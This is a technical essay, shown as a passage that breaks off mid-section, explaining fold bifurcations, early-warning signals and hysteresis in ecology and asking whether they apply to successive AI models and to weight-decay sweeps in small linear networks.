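# Stable states, restoring forces and hysteresis across separately trained AI models

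## What a fold bifurcation is and how a system near one behaves

Early-warning theory is a branch of applied mathematics that tries to explain why some systems change suddenly and to find measurements that reveal such a change in advance. These systems show little sign of trouble while conditions around them slowly worsen, then flip into a very different state. Most researchers in the field are ecologists and climate scientists, who study lakes that turn murky, grasslands that turn to desert and ocean currents that may shut down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the subject and also covers epileptic seizures and financial crashes.

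The theory assumes that a system sits in a stable state, that something pulls it back after a disturbance, and that a gradual external change can destroy that stability. It is unclear whether any of these assumptions holds for AI. Developers train most new models from random starting weights, so there may be no continuing system to disturb and nothing to pull it back. It is also unclear whether a capability that appeared suddenly as training compute grew would disappear along the same path if compute shrank. These questions are hard to ask properly without exact terms, which are easiest to learn through the example of a pasture.

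### A pasture and its herd

Ecologists have used the following model of overgrazing since the 1970s:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation and c is the most the herd can eat per unit of time. The first term is growth, which is slow on a bare pasture, fastest at V = 5, and slow again as the vegetation nears its ceiling of 10. The second term is grazing. The herd eats at almost its full rate when plants are plentiful and much more slowly when they are sparse.

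The vegetation, V, is the state variable, the quantity whose present value helps determine the system's future. The herd size, c, is the control parameter, an outside condition that someone varies while the state responds. At c = 1, growth and grazing balance at V = 8.9. If a dry spell cuts V to 8.5, growth exceeds grazing and V rises back, and if a wet spell lifts V to 9.3, grazing exceeds growth and V falls back. So 8.9 is a stable state, and the imbalance between growth and grazing that drives V back towards it is the restoring force. The return rate, which is how fast a small disturbance dies away, is 0.78 here, so a little under half of the disturbance is left after one unit of time.

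As the herd slowly grows to c = 2.6, the vegetation falls to 5.0. That level may not look alarming, but the return rate has dropped to 0.04 and a disturbance takes about 18 units of time to halve. The stable state disappears when c rises very slightly above 2.6. Once V is below 5, each loss of vegetation also reduces growth, while the herd keeps eating at nearly its full rate. V keeps falling until it reaches about 0.4, where the plants are too sparse for the herd to find many of them. Selling a few animals will not bring the pasture back, because the bare state persists until c falls below about 1.79.

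### The fold, worked through

A simpler equation has the same behaviour and makes the arithmetic easy:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state variable and a is the control parameter. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent cubic to study climate tipping. The simplest equation is enough because all systems of this type behave alike close to the point of collapse.

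The system is at rest where a + x − x³ = 0, or a = x³ − x. Plotting x against a gives an S-shaped curve. For any a between −0.385 and 0.385, the curve has three resting points. The lowest and highest are stable. The middle one is unstable because any small push away from it grows, and it separates the starting points that lead to the lower stable state from those that lead to the upper one. The curve turns back on itself where the slope of x³ − x is zero, which happens when 3x² = 1. The lower branch therefore ends at x = −0.577, where a = 0.385, and the upper branch ends at x = 0.577, where a = −0.385. At each of these points, a stable state and an unstable state merge and vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation or saddle-node bifurcation.

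To get the return rate, take a stable state x* and add a small disturbance y. To a good approximation dy/dt = (1 − 3x*²)y, so the disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate 3x*² − 1. Along the lower branch this gives:

| a | Stable state | Unstable state | Distance between them | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
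| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The fall of the return rate towards zero is called critical slowing down. Close to the fold, the return rate is roughly 2.6 times the square root of the remaining distance in a, so it drops most steeply just before the fold. At a = 0.3, the system is 78% of the way from a = 0 to the fold but has lost only 57% of its return rate.

When a rises to 0.39, no lower state is left, and the system moves to the upper branch, at about x = 1.16. If a then falls back to 0, the system rests at x = 1, although it rested at x = −1 at the same value of a on the way up. x drops back to the lower branch only when a falls below −0.385. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, the control parameter has to go back well past the point of the first jump before the system returns.

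Hysteresis appears only if the system keeps its current state as a changes. If an experimenter instead resets x to zero at each new value of a, the system rises to the upper branch whenever a is positive and falls to the lower branch whenever a is negative. The results then jump at a = 0 whether a is raised or lowered, so they show no hysteresis, even though the equation contains two folds.

### The same thing in generations

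Time does not have to flow smoothly. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, point out that for creatures whose generations don't overlap, such as many insects, a step-by-step rule is the better description:

x(n+1) = F(x(n), c)

The generation map F determines the state of the next generation from the current state and the outside conditions c. A fixed point x* is a state that F maps to itself, so each generation repeats the last. Bury and colleagues use such a map to simulate a population under harvesting. With no harvest, the population settles at 10. As the harvest rate rises, it shrinks gradually to about 4.4 at a rate of 2.36, where the map has a fold. Past that rate, it collapses to about 0.3.

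The multiplier, m, is the slope of the generation map at a fixed point, and it gives the share of a small disturbance that survives one generation. If generation n is a small distance y from the fixed point, generation n+1 is about m·y from it, and after k generations the distance is about mᵏ·y. In the harvesting model without any harvest, m is 0.25, so a disturbance almost disappears within three generations. With m = 0.9, about a third of it remains after ten. With m = 0, the next generation inherits none of it. How much one AI model inherits from the one before it is a separate, empirical question. If m is negative, successive generations fall on opposite sides of the fixed point. The fixed point is stable as long as m is between −1 and 1.

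A disturbance that decays at the return rate λ for a time T shrinks by the factor e^(−λT), which is the multiplier m. A return rate near zero therefore means a multiplier near +1.

A fold can therefore occur only where m reaches +1. On a graph of F, with this generation's state on the horizontal axis and the next generation's on the vertical axis, fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two states are equal. Where the curve crosses the diagonal at an angle, a small change in c moves the fixed point slightly but cannot remove it. A small change can remove the fixed point only where the curve is tangent to the diagonal, which has a slope of 1.

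The standard example, which LibreTexts' *Bifurcations in Discrete Time Models* works through, is

x(n+1) = x(n) + r − x(n)²

For positive r, the map has two fixed points, √r and −√r. The fixed point at √r is stable, with multiplier 1 − 2√r. This multiplier is 0.2 at r = 0.16, 0.6 at r = 0.04, and 0.9 at r = 0.0025. At r = 0 the two fixed points merge with a multiplier of exactly +1, and for negative r there are none.

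According to the theorem in a University of British Columbia lecture, *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 18* (2023), a multiplier of +1 guarantees a fold only if changing c moves the graph up or down at that point and the graph is curved there. If either condition fails, a multiplier of +1 may indicate some other bifurcation. If the multiplier instead reaches −1, the state typically starts to alternate between two values.

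Real systems are never left in peace, so add a random shock to each generation, with variance s²:

y(n+1) = m·y(n) + shock

The shock is independent of everything before it, so the variances add. If V is the variance of y in one generation, the next has variance m²V + s². The two are equal once V has settled, which gives

V = s²/(1 − m²)

With m = 0.2 the state varies hardly more than the shocks themselves, since V is 1.04s². With m = 0.6 it is 1.56s², with m = 0.9 it is 5.3s², and with m = 0.99 it is 50s². The correlation between one generation and the next is simply m, so it climbs towards 1 at the same time. (For smooth time the corresponding variance is σ²/2λ, where σ measures the strength of the noise.)

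Rising variance and rising correlation between successive states are the two classic warning signals. They are appealing because an observer can look for them without deliberately disturbing the system. When Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population far from its fold and then nearer to it, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.90. The formula assumes that s² is constant. If the shocks get bigger, the variance rises even though the multiplier and the stability of the system don't change.

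### Abrupt changes that are not folds

A sudden jump in a record is weak evidence of a fold, because several other mechanisms produce one.

The simplest is a steep response that never doubles back. Give the cubic a second parameter, as Mitchener, in *Cusp Catastrophe How-to*, does:

dx/dt = a + rx − x³

The worked example had r = 1. With r = −0.1, there is a single resting point for every a. As a goes from −0.3 to 0.3, x goes from −0.62 to 0.62, and a third of that change falls within the middle tenth of the range. Somebody who sampled only a few values of a could easily mistake this for a jump, but x retraces the same curve when a comes back down, so there is no hysteresis. The grazing model can also respond steeply without a fold. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, varied the ceiling on vegetation and got a fold with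 a ceiling of 10, a steep but continuous decline at 5.2 and a gentle one at 2. A steep response and a fold may be impossible to tell apart while the parameter moves in only one direction. Reversing the parameter distinguishes them, as does finding two different stable states under identical conditions.

Noise can also push a system out of a stable state that still exists. At a = 0.3 in the worked example, the system returns to the lower state after any brief push smaller than 0.45, the distance to the unstable state. A larger push sends it to the upper branch. A state is metastable if, like this one, it withstands small disturbances but noise will eventually produce one large enough to push the system out. If a stays constant, so does the return rate, and there is no trend to detect before the jump.

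If the control parameter moves towards a fold slowly enough, noise is certain to push the system out of its current state before the parameter reaches the fold, as *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (2011) explains. The same paper describes a case in which conditions approach a fold and then retreat. The return rate falls and recovers without a jump, and an analyst may dismiss the episode as a false alarm, even though a jump was likely for a while.

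Some bifurcations have no hysteresis. Suppose the herd eats in proportion to the vegetation, so that dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV. The stable state is then 10(1 − c) and the return rate is 1 − c, so both fall to zero as c rises to 1. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two resting points meet and exchange stability. If the herd shrinks again, the vegetation regrows along the same line, as long as a few plants are left.

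The onset can be much sharper than that. One example is the map x(n+1) = (1 + μ)x(n) − x(n)³, from the University of Manchester course notes *Maps and their bifurcation*. Its stable state is zero for every negative μ and splits into two branches, at plus and minus √μ, when μ becomes positive. By μ = 0.01 the state is 0.1 away from zero. The multiplier reaches +1 at the threshold, as it does at a fold, but x returns to zero as soon as μ does. So even a well-measured multiplier close to +1 would not establish that a system was about to jump, or that it would be hard to bring back.

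All of the above assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's own response. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) gives the example of a state that follows a moving equilibrium. The state keeps up as long as the equilibrium moves slower than a critical speed. Above that speed, it falls behind and never catches up, even though the equilibrium is stable throughout. A single large step in outside conditions can also shift a system that has only one stable state and no threshold, with no slowing down beforehand to warn of it.

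### Slowing down as a warning

The return rate goes to zero at several kinds of bifurcation, so slowing down is not specific to the fold. Kéfi and colleagues wrote their paper because other researchers kept treating it as if it were. They simulated the fold, the steep continuous decline, the gentle decline, a transcritical bifurcation and a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady population begins to cycle. Variance and correlation rose in all five cases, though less steeply in the gentle decline, where the return rate never reaches zero. Slowing down measures sensitivity to disturbance, and a system that is becoming more sensitive may be heading for a collapse or for a change that is easy to reverse.

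The finer detail of the fluctuations may reveal some of the missing information. Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated series that approached five types of bifurcation. It identified folds with high accuracy, but it often confused transcritical bifurcations with pitchforks, the type in the Manchester example. It could also classify bifurcations only as types its makers had listed.

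The opposite failure, a collapse without slowing down, also occurs. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected models, many of them chaotic, in which a population's variance stays flat or falls before the population crashes. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur*, found collapses without warning in fairly simple ecological models and attributed the lack of warning to the direction in which the system slows down. A system with several state variables may recover slowly from one combination of disturbances and quickly from all the others, so someone monitoring the wrong variable sees nothing unusual.

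Tests on living systems have had mixed results. People usually cite two successes. In a laboratory study of yeast, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading* (2012), researchers first mapped the fold by experiment, then saw fluctuations grow larger and last longer as populations approached it. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years and kept a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But in both cases the researchers had good reason to expect a fold before they started, and they drove the system towards it themselves.

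A November 2026 study comes closer to the situation of someone who can only observe a system. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperature records from ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, and five were treated and survived. Variance and correlation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but they often rose in the surviving hives too. They scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 and correlation 0.48 on daily averages, and they scored 0.53 and 0.38 on readings taken every 20 minutes.

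Ten hives is a small sample, and temperature is a rough measure of colony strength. The mathematical colony models the team examined had a transcritical bifurcation where earlier work had often assumed a fold. Slowing down should also precede a transcritical bifurcation, so the type of bifurcation does not by itself explain the poor scores. The best signal in both sets of records was average temperature, which dropped as colonies weakened and scored 0.57 in one set and 0.66 in the other.

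## What one trained model passes on to the next

A generation map computes the next state from the present one, so something must carry over between them. In a grazed pasture, the surviving plants carry over. When a developer trains each model from random weights, possibly nothing carries over, in which case most of the theory of the fold does not apply.

### If nothing carries over

Before a training run, a developer settles the design of the network, the data, the training code and the amount of compute. Call all of this the recipe, and let c stand for it. If the recipe stays fixed and every model starts from random weights, the capability of the next model is

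x(n+1) = g(c) + shock

Here g(c) is the average capability that the recipe produces, and the shock is the random variation due to the seed. The present model's capability, x(n), does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it does not affect the next model and the multiplier is zero at every c.

Suppose a recipe averages 60 points on some test and one model scores 66. If half of a disturbance survived each generation, the next three models would average 63, 61.5 and 60.75. With a multiplier m of zero, the next model averages 60. The settled variance, s²/(1 − m²), is then s² whatever c is, and the scores of successive models are uncorrelated. Because recovery always takes one generation, there is no slowing down to detect.

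There is no hysteresis either. A model trained with compute c has an average capability of g(c) whether its predecessors had more compute or less, so capability retraces the same curve when c comes back down. The map also has no fold, because a fold requires a multiplier of +1 and the map never has one.

Capability can still jump, since g might be almost flat up to some amount of compute and then rise steeply. But the jump happens at the same c whether compute is increasing or decreasing, so it is a steep response rather than hysteresis. The cubic equation has two folds, yet it also showed no hysteresis when an experimenter kept resetting x. Something similar could be true of AI training. Within a single run, each step starts from the weights the last step left, so a run may well have stable states and folds of its own. Anyone who compares only finished models, each trained from scratch,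 would miss any hysteresis within the runs.

Calling this a restoring force is also a stretch. The developer sets the 66-point model aside and trains another from scratch, so nothing pulls the original model back to 60.

The scores of such models can nevertheless resemble those of a system slowing down, with rising variance and correlation between successive models. Some of the luck in training probably acts like slightly more or less compute, so that a model's score is x = g(c + e), where c is compute and e is a small random number. The spread of scores then grows with the slope of g, and where g is ten times as steep, the variance is about a hundred times as large. The recipe can produce the correlation, because developers keep raising compute and good models therefore tend to follow good models. Subtracting the trend removes only part of this correlation, since a compute budget that is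 above trend this year will probably be above it next year. The multiplier can be measured by changing the present model while keeping the recipe the same, then checking whether the next model comes out different.

### What can carry a state forward

Developers rarely seal a recipe off from earlier models. At least five things can pass from one generation to the next:

| Channel | State variable | Where the state belongs |
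|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints: training continues from saved weights | The weights | The model |
| Distillation: a new model learns to imitate an older one's outputs | The older model's behaviour | The model |
| Model-written training data | The contents of the data pool, including its errors | The development process |
| AI-written code | The code, and the skill of the models that write it | The model with its scaffolding, for an agent's own tools; the development process, for training code |
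| Researchers' knowledge of what works | The methods that researchers know and trust | The development process |

In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) give ecologists a rule for distinguishing state from outside conditions. An outside condition affects the system, but the system does not affect it. A factor that also responds to the system is part of it, unless the factor changes so slowly that it is effectively constant. By this rule, a library of old books is an outside condition and belongs to c, while text that the last model wrote is state and belongs to x. A recipe that researchers revise after seeing the last model's results is also partly state. The same company could therefore have a multiplier of zero for its weights and close to one for its know-how.

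Training from scratch is also less common than the number of newly named models suggests. DeepSeek trained V3.2 by continuing from a checkpoint of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI had not fully retrained a base model since GPT-4.5. This implies that it built the releases in between, including GPT-5.4, at least partly on older weights.

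A developer can also copy only some of the weights. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean language model with 250 billion weights. The company copied 5.69 billion of them, about 2.3%, from Solar Open 1 and gave the rest random starting values. To measure the effect, it trained a slightly smaller trial model with and without the copied weights. The model reached a given prediction error after 12.6 billion tokens (fragments of text) with the copied weights, compared with 21.5 billion without them.

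That head start is useful, but the trial doesn't measure the multiplier. It compared having a parent with having none, while the multiplier concerns the children of two slightly different parents. If any competent parent gave the same head start, the multiplier would be zero, however many tokens the copying saved. The comparison also comes from the beginning of training. The real model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the finished models would have differed.

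Solar Open 2 also used distillation. Upstage trained twelve specialist models, then trained a student to match the relevant specialist's predictions on text that the student itself produced. Because the specialists came from the same generation as the student, this distillation carried nothing over from an older model.

A model trained on another model's output may learn more than its developers intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes became fond of cats too, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, traits may pass less easily in full-scale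 training.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher can strengthen other traits in the student, so a single multiplier would be too simple. To use invented numbers, half of a disturbance to either of two traits might pass to the same trait in the next model, and 0.6 of it to the other trait. Someone who disturbed and measured only one trait for one generation would conclude that disturbances die away. But if both traits start one unit too high, each will be 1.1 units too high in the next generation, and the disturbance will keep growing.

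The share of model-written data is a poor guide to the multiplier, because such data need not come from a model's direct predecessor and developers filter it. Upstage, for example, used four parts of real data to six parts of synthetic data. For its programming tasks, it had language models build the test environments, and it kept a task only if the test failed on the original code and passed once the known correction was in place. Most environments built by an incompetent model would fail this check, so the check works as a restoring force. For other tasks, a language model judged the quality of the material, and the judge's own preferences could pass to the new model. Experiments with retraining loops measure how strong such inheritance can get.

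AI-written code can outlast the model that wrote it. If an agent's owner replaces its model with one trained from scratch but keeps the tools, prompts and notes that earlier models wrote, part of the old state remains. Scaffolding can also influence the next model's weights. Upstage trained its coding agent with five different scaffolds because a model trained with only one adapts too closely to that scaffold's tools. A bug in training code affects every later model until someone fixes it.

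Researchers' knowledge probably fades most slowly. Upstage tried its design changes on small models first, and found that the new design reached a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 210 billion tokens, while the old design needed 671 billion. If researchers forgot nothing, the multiplier would be 1 at every level of knowledge. Successive generations would then be highly correlated and the variance would keep growing, but there would be no stable state for a fold to destroy. Cutting compute would not retrace the old curve, since at this scale the new design matches the old one's score with less than a third of the tokens. The curve changes because the researchers have found a better g, even though the result looks like hysteresis.

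Outsiders often cannot tell which of these channels a developer used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 criteria to score how much the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families disclosed about pretraining, the main stage of training. Among 24 pairs of neighbouring releases, the later one scored lower in 11 and higher in six. Even OLMo 3, which they class as open-source, lost the credit OLMo 2 had earned for naming the models it depended on. They also warn that a shared family name does not show that the data or procedures stayed the same.

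### Carry-over without a fold

Even if a model inherits a good deal from its predecessor, there may be no fold. The following map is an illustration and not a model of AI:

x(n+1) = c + 2x(n)²/(1 + x(n)²)

Each generation receives c from outside and inherits the second term from its parent. A parent with a small x passes on almost nothing. As x grows, the inherited amount rises steeply and then levels off towards 2.

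The table shows the settled state as c rises slowly from zero and then falls again. The last column uses the same map with a coefficient of 1 instead of 2.

| c | Coefficient 2, c rising | Coefficient 2, c falling | Coefficient 1, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.14 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.17 |

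With coefficient 2, the state rises gradually to about 0.30 as c increases, jumps to 1.54 near c = 0.135, and falls back only when c returns to 0. These thresholds occur where the slope of the map, 4x/(1 + x²)², equals 1, which happens at x = 0.296 and x = 1. Substituting these values into the fixed-point equation c = x − 2x²/(1 + x²) gives c = 0.135 and c = 0.

With coefficient 1, the slope never exceeds 0.65. Inheritance still matters, since about 12% of a small disturbance at the steepest point remains after five generations. But each c has only one stable state, and the state follows the same curve whether c is rising or falling.

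For a general coefficient k, the steepest slope is 0.65k, so the folds exist only if k is above about 1.54. At that value they merge in a cusp, which *Threshold Networks* (2026) describes as the point where a gradual, reversible response turns into an abrupt one with hysteresis. The multiplier measures how strongly the inheritance depends on the parent. If every generation inherited exactly 2 units regardless of its parent, the multiplier would be zero even though the inheritance was large.

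The jump may also be slow when measured in generations. If the state settles at c = 0.13 and c then rises to 0.14, just past the fold, the state takes 34 generations to climb above 1, but the longest sequence in the audit by Islam and Zaman has six entries. If c rises to 0.3 instead, the climb takes only four generations, but a step that large skips most of the approach to the fold, where slowing down would have been visible.

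### A fold by assumption

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the fold directly to AI, using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of folds, cusps and similar sudden changes. Here x is some measurable attribute of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, and α is the control parameter. Perrier assumes that the system rests in a safe state near x = 0 until α passes a critical value, at which point that state is lost and x jumps to a large value. He then lets α vary at random and tries to relate the probability of crossing the critical value to the probability of extreme damage.

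So the paper assumes the fold and does not show that AI has one. It uses no data and does not explain how training would produce a fold. It also leaves open what α is. Candidates include compute, data and the strength of adversarial attacks.

The worked formula, V = x³ − αx, does not fit the assumptions either. V is a landscape, and the system moves downhill on it. The system can rest only where the slope, 3x² − α, is zero, which is at x = √(α/3) or x = −√(α/3). For negative α there is no such point, so the side that should be safe has no safe state. For positive α the stable state is √(α/3), which grows continuously from zero without a jump. Reversing the sign of α would restore a safe state below the threshold, but above the threshold x would fall without limit and never reach a new state.

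A bigger problem for studying hysteresis is that damage in the paper depends only on the present value of α. It is zero below the threshold and a function of α above it, so it disappears if α falls back below the threshold. This is the zero-multiplier case again, with a jump in g.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) is about AI's users. It derives its folds and cusp from equations for how skills and adoption change together. Readers can therefore check which assumptions produce them, but the derivation is not evidence that the folds exist in the world.

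### How ecologists test for two stable states

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about what would prove that a system has more than one stable state. In *Historical Events Can Influence Community Structure*, Sutherland (1989) recalls hanging tiles in the water under a dock in North Carolina and watching marine animals settle on them. Tiles hung in successive months developed entirely different communities. Larvae of some species settled thickly on new tiles but stayed off older ones nearby, where adults of other species already lived. In 1974 he published this as evidence for multiple stable states.

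Connell and Sousa objected in 1983 that a state counts as stable only if it lasts through at least one complete turnover, in which every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. The communities on Sutherland's tiles do not meet this standard. *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems* (Knowlton, 2004) explains that the first settlers kept others out while they lived, but nothing preserved the community after they died.

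A training run is a lot like one of those tiles. The seed corresponds to the order in which larvae arrive, and two runs of the same recipe can produce quite different models. Each model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. But the next run from random weights starts over, like a new tile, so even a large difference between models trained from different seeds is not evidence that a succession of models has two stable states.

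Schröder and colleagues searched the literature for experiments that tested for alternative stable states and found 35. Thirteen found them and eight showed that there were none. The other 14 were unsuitable, mostly because they were too short. The experiments used four kinds of test, and each has a version for AI.

To test for a discontinuity, the experimenter raises a parameter, lowers it again, and checks whether the state jumps at different values on the way up and down. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, did this conclusively. Schröder and colleagues point out that varying the parameter across separate experimental units cannot reveal a discontinuity. The usual plot of capability against compute therefore cannot reveal one, because each point is a separately trained model. A proper test would follow one line of models, each inheriting something from the last. The experimenter would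 raise compute in small steps, train enough generations at each step for the state to settle, and then lower it again. The parameter must go clearly past the threshold, because the state hardly moves right at the threshold.

In a test for **non-recovery**, the experimenter disturbs a system, stops, and waits to see whether it returns to its earlier state. The system did not return in three experiments and did in five, and another seven experiments were unsuitable. With AI, one could train an unwanted trait into a model, or remove a skill, and then train its successors with the original recipe. This tests stability only if something carries over from one model to the next. If every model starts from random weights and nothing else carries over, the next model will have recovered whether or not the earlier state was stable.

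A divergence test starts several copies of the system in different states under identical conditions. Six experiments found lasting differences, two did not, and five were unsuitable. The AI version needs two different parent models and the same training recipe for both. If the parents differ only slightly, dividing the average difference between their children, taken over many seeds, by the difference between the parents gives an estimate of the multiplier. Parents that differ a lot can reveal a second stable state, but only at the right value of c. In the toy map with coefficient 2, lines that start at 0.4 and 0.6 end up at 0.14 and 1.46 when c is 0.1, but both end up in the same place when c is 0.2.

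In a random divergence experiment, the experimenter treats all copies identically and waits for chance to separate them. Three such experiments found alternative states, one did not, and one was unsuitable. For AI, this would mean starting many lines from the same parent with different seeds. To show alternative states, the descendants of each cluster would have to stay in it, since two clusters in the first generation would only repeat Sutherland's result.

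The discontinuity test changes the conditions, while the other three hold them fixed. Beisner et al. (2003) trace part of the dispute over evidence to a similar split, since ecologists use "alternative stable states" in two contexts. In one, a disturbance can push a system from one state to another under constant conditions. In the other, a change in conditions can move or remove the states themselves. For AI, a test that damages a model disturbs it under constant conditions, while a test that cuts its successor's compute changes the conditions.

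Many ecologists think that requiring a full turnover is too strict in practice. Knowlton notes that corals live too long for anyone to watch a reef for several generations. Mumby (2009) calls field experiments on the question almost prohibitively difficult, partly for that reason and partly because manipulating reefs on a large scale raises ethical problems. He and his colleagues relied on a computer model of Caribbean reefs, which matched independent field data from Jamaica and had two stable states under some conditions. Experimental results may reflect the same difficulty. Schröder and colleagues found alternative states in ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments but in only three of the nine conclusive field experiments, and the laboratory work mostly used small, short-lived organisms.

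Knowlton also doubts that we should be asking whether a state is permanent. After disease killed most of the Caribbean's *Diadema* sea urchins in the early 1980s, the population showed little sign of recovery for almost two decades. It might have reached a second stable state or just been returning very slowly to the first, and there may never be enough data to tell which. The difference matters little for conservation, and the same could be said of AI. With a multiplier of 0.9, an unwanted trait takes between six and seven generations to halve. At two generations a year, that is more than three years, which would matter to users even though the trait is bound to fade.

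It is unclear what counts as a turnover for AI. If every model starts from random weights, each generation replaces all of them. In a line of checkpoints, the weights change but are never replaced, so the line is more like one long-lived coral than a population. A strict test could check whether the state carries over to a model with fresh weights, for instance through training data. For a whole development process, a full turnover would include the staff, code and data, and could take many years.

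In other respects, AI is much easier to experiment on than a reef. A researcher can copy a network exactly, disturb one copy, keep the other as a control, and repeat the experiment with new seeds. With small networks, it also takes little compute to raise a parameter and lower it again while the same weights keep training.

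## Experiments that keep training the same network

Within a single training run, the weights are the state variable. Each update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so inheritance is certain, and a run amounts to many thousands of tiny generations. Most experiments that change an outside condition partway through a run use very small networks. For one type of network, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the folds.

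### A fold worked out from the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. To keep the weights small, developers often add an L2 penalty to the loss, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, has much the same effect. The strength of the penalty, β, is the control parameter below.

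A deep linear network is a stack of layers without the nonlinear step that ordinary networks have between layers. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. For suitable data, the problem splits into separate features, each with its own equation. Let η be the strength of a feature in the data and λ the strength the network gives it. At λ = 0 the feature has no effect on the network's output, and at λ = η the network has fully learned the feature.

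Suppose that L layers share the work equally. Each contributes a weight w, with w multiplied by itself L times giving λ, so the squared weights add up to Lλ^(2/L). If the penalty is β/2 times that sum, then

loss = ½(λ − η)² + ½βLλ^(2/L)

The network is at rest where the slope of the loss is zero:

λ − η + βλ^(2/L − 1) = 0

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) uses the same condition. Its main formula for the loss omits the factor L. Without that factor, the folds would be at L times the values of β given below, but both the condition and the paper's measurements require it.

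With three layers and η = 0.8, the condition becomes β = (0.8 − λ)λ^(1/3). As λ goes from 0 to 0.8, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. It peaks where 0.8 − λ = 3λ, which gives λ = 0.2 and β = 0.6 × 0.2^(1/3) = 0.351. For any smaller β there are two solutions, a stable one above λ = 0.2 and an unstable one below it. The two solutions merge and vanish in a fold at β = 0.351.

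The network also has a stable state at λ = 0 for every positive β, which the condition leaves out because it assumes a positive λ. When all three weights are small, the benefit of increasing them grows as w³ and the penalty grows as w², so the penalty is larger and training returns the weights to zero. With two layers, both grow as w². λ then settles at zero if β is above η and at η − β otherwise, so the feature fades out continuously as β rises and there is no fold. Ziyin and Ueda (2023) found this difference between networks with one hidden layer and deeper ones in *Zeroth, first, and second-order phase transitions in deep neural networks*.

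The table gives the three-layer case with η = 0.8. A barrier is how much the loss must rise before the network can cross the unstable state.

| β | Learned state | Unstable state | Return rate of learned state | Barrier out of zero | Barrier out of learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 1.72 | 0.001 | 0.198 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
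| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.040 | under 0.001 |

The return rate is λ^(1/3)(4λ − 0.8) per unit of training time, where training time is the learning rate (the size of each step) multiplied by the number of steps. The return rate falls to zero at the fold, so as β rises, critical slowing down should occur before the network loses a learned feature.

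The zero state has no matching fold as β decreases. It stays stable until β reaches zero, although the barrier around it becomes very low. Without noise, a network that had lost the feature would not regain it at any positive β. The two barriers are equal at β = 0.295, where λ is half of η. Above that β, the learned state has a higher total loss than the zero state, even though it makes smaller errors.

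### Networks trapped by their history

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights. Their data had two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, so the folds should lie at β = 0.411 and 0.351. When they changed β in steps of 0.01 and let the network settle each time, the test error jumped at 0.42 and 0.36. One appendix describes a rising sweep and another a falling one. The positions of the jumps fit a rising sweep, because in a falling sweep the network would have started with neither feature and should have stayed that way even at β well below both folds.

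Their most important experiment compared networks with different histories at the same β of 0.32. A network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A second network had first trained at β = 0.361, just past the weaker feature's fold, and had lost that feature. When they lowered β to 0.32 and continued training, the network took about 5,500 epochs to regain the feature. A third network had lost both features at β = 0.43. At 0.32, it needed more than 7,000 epochs to regain one feature and more than 10,000 in total to regain both. They repeated each experiment with 50 seeds.

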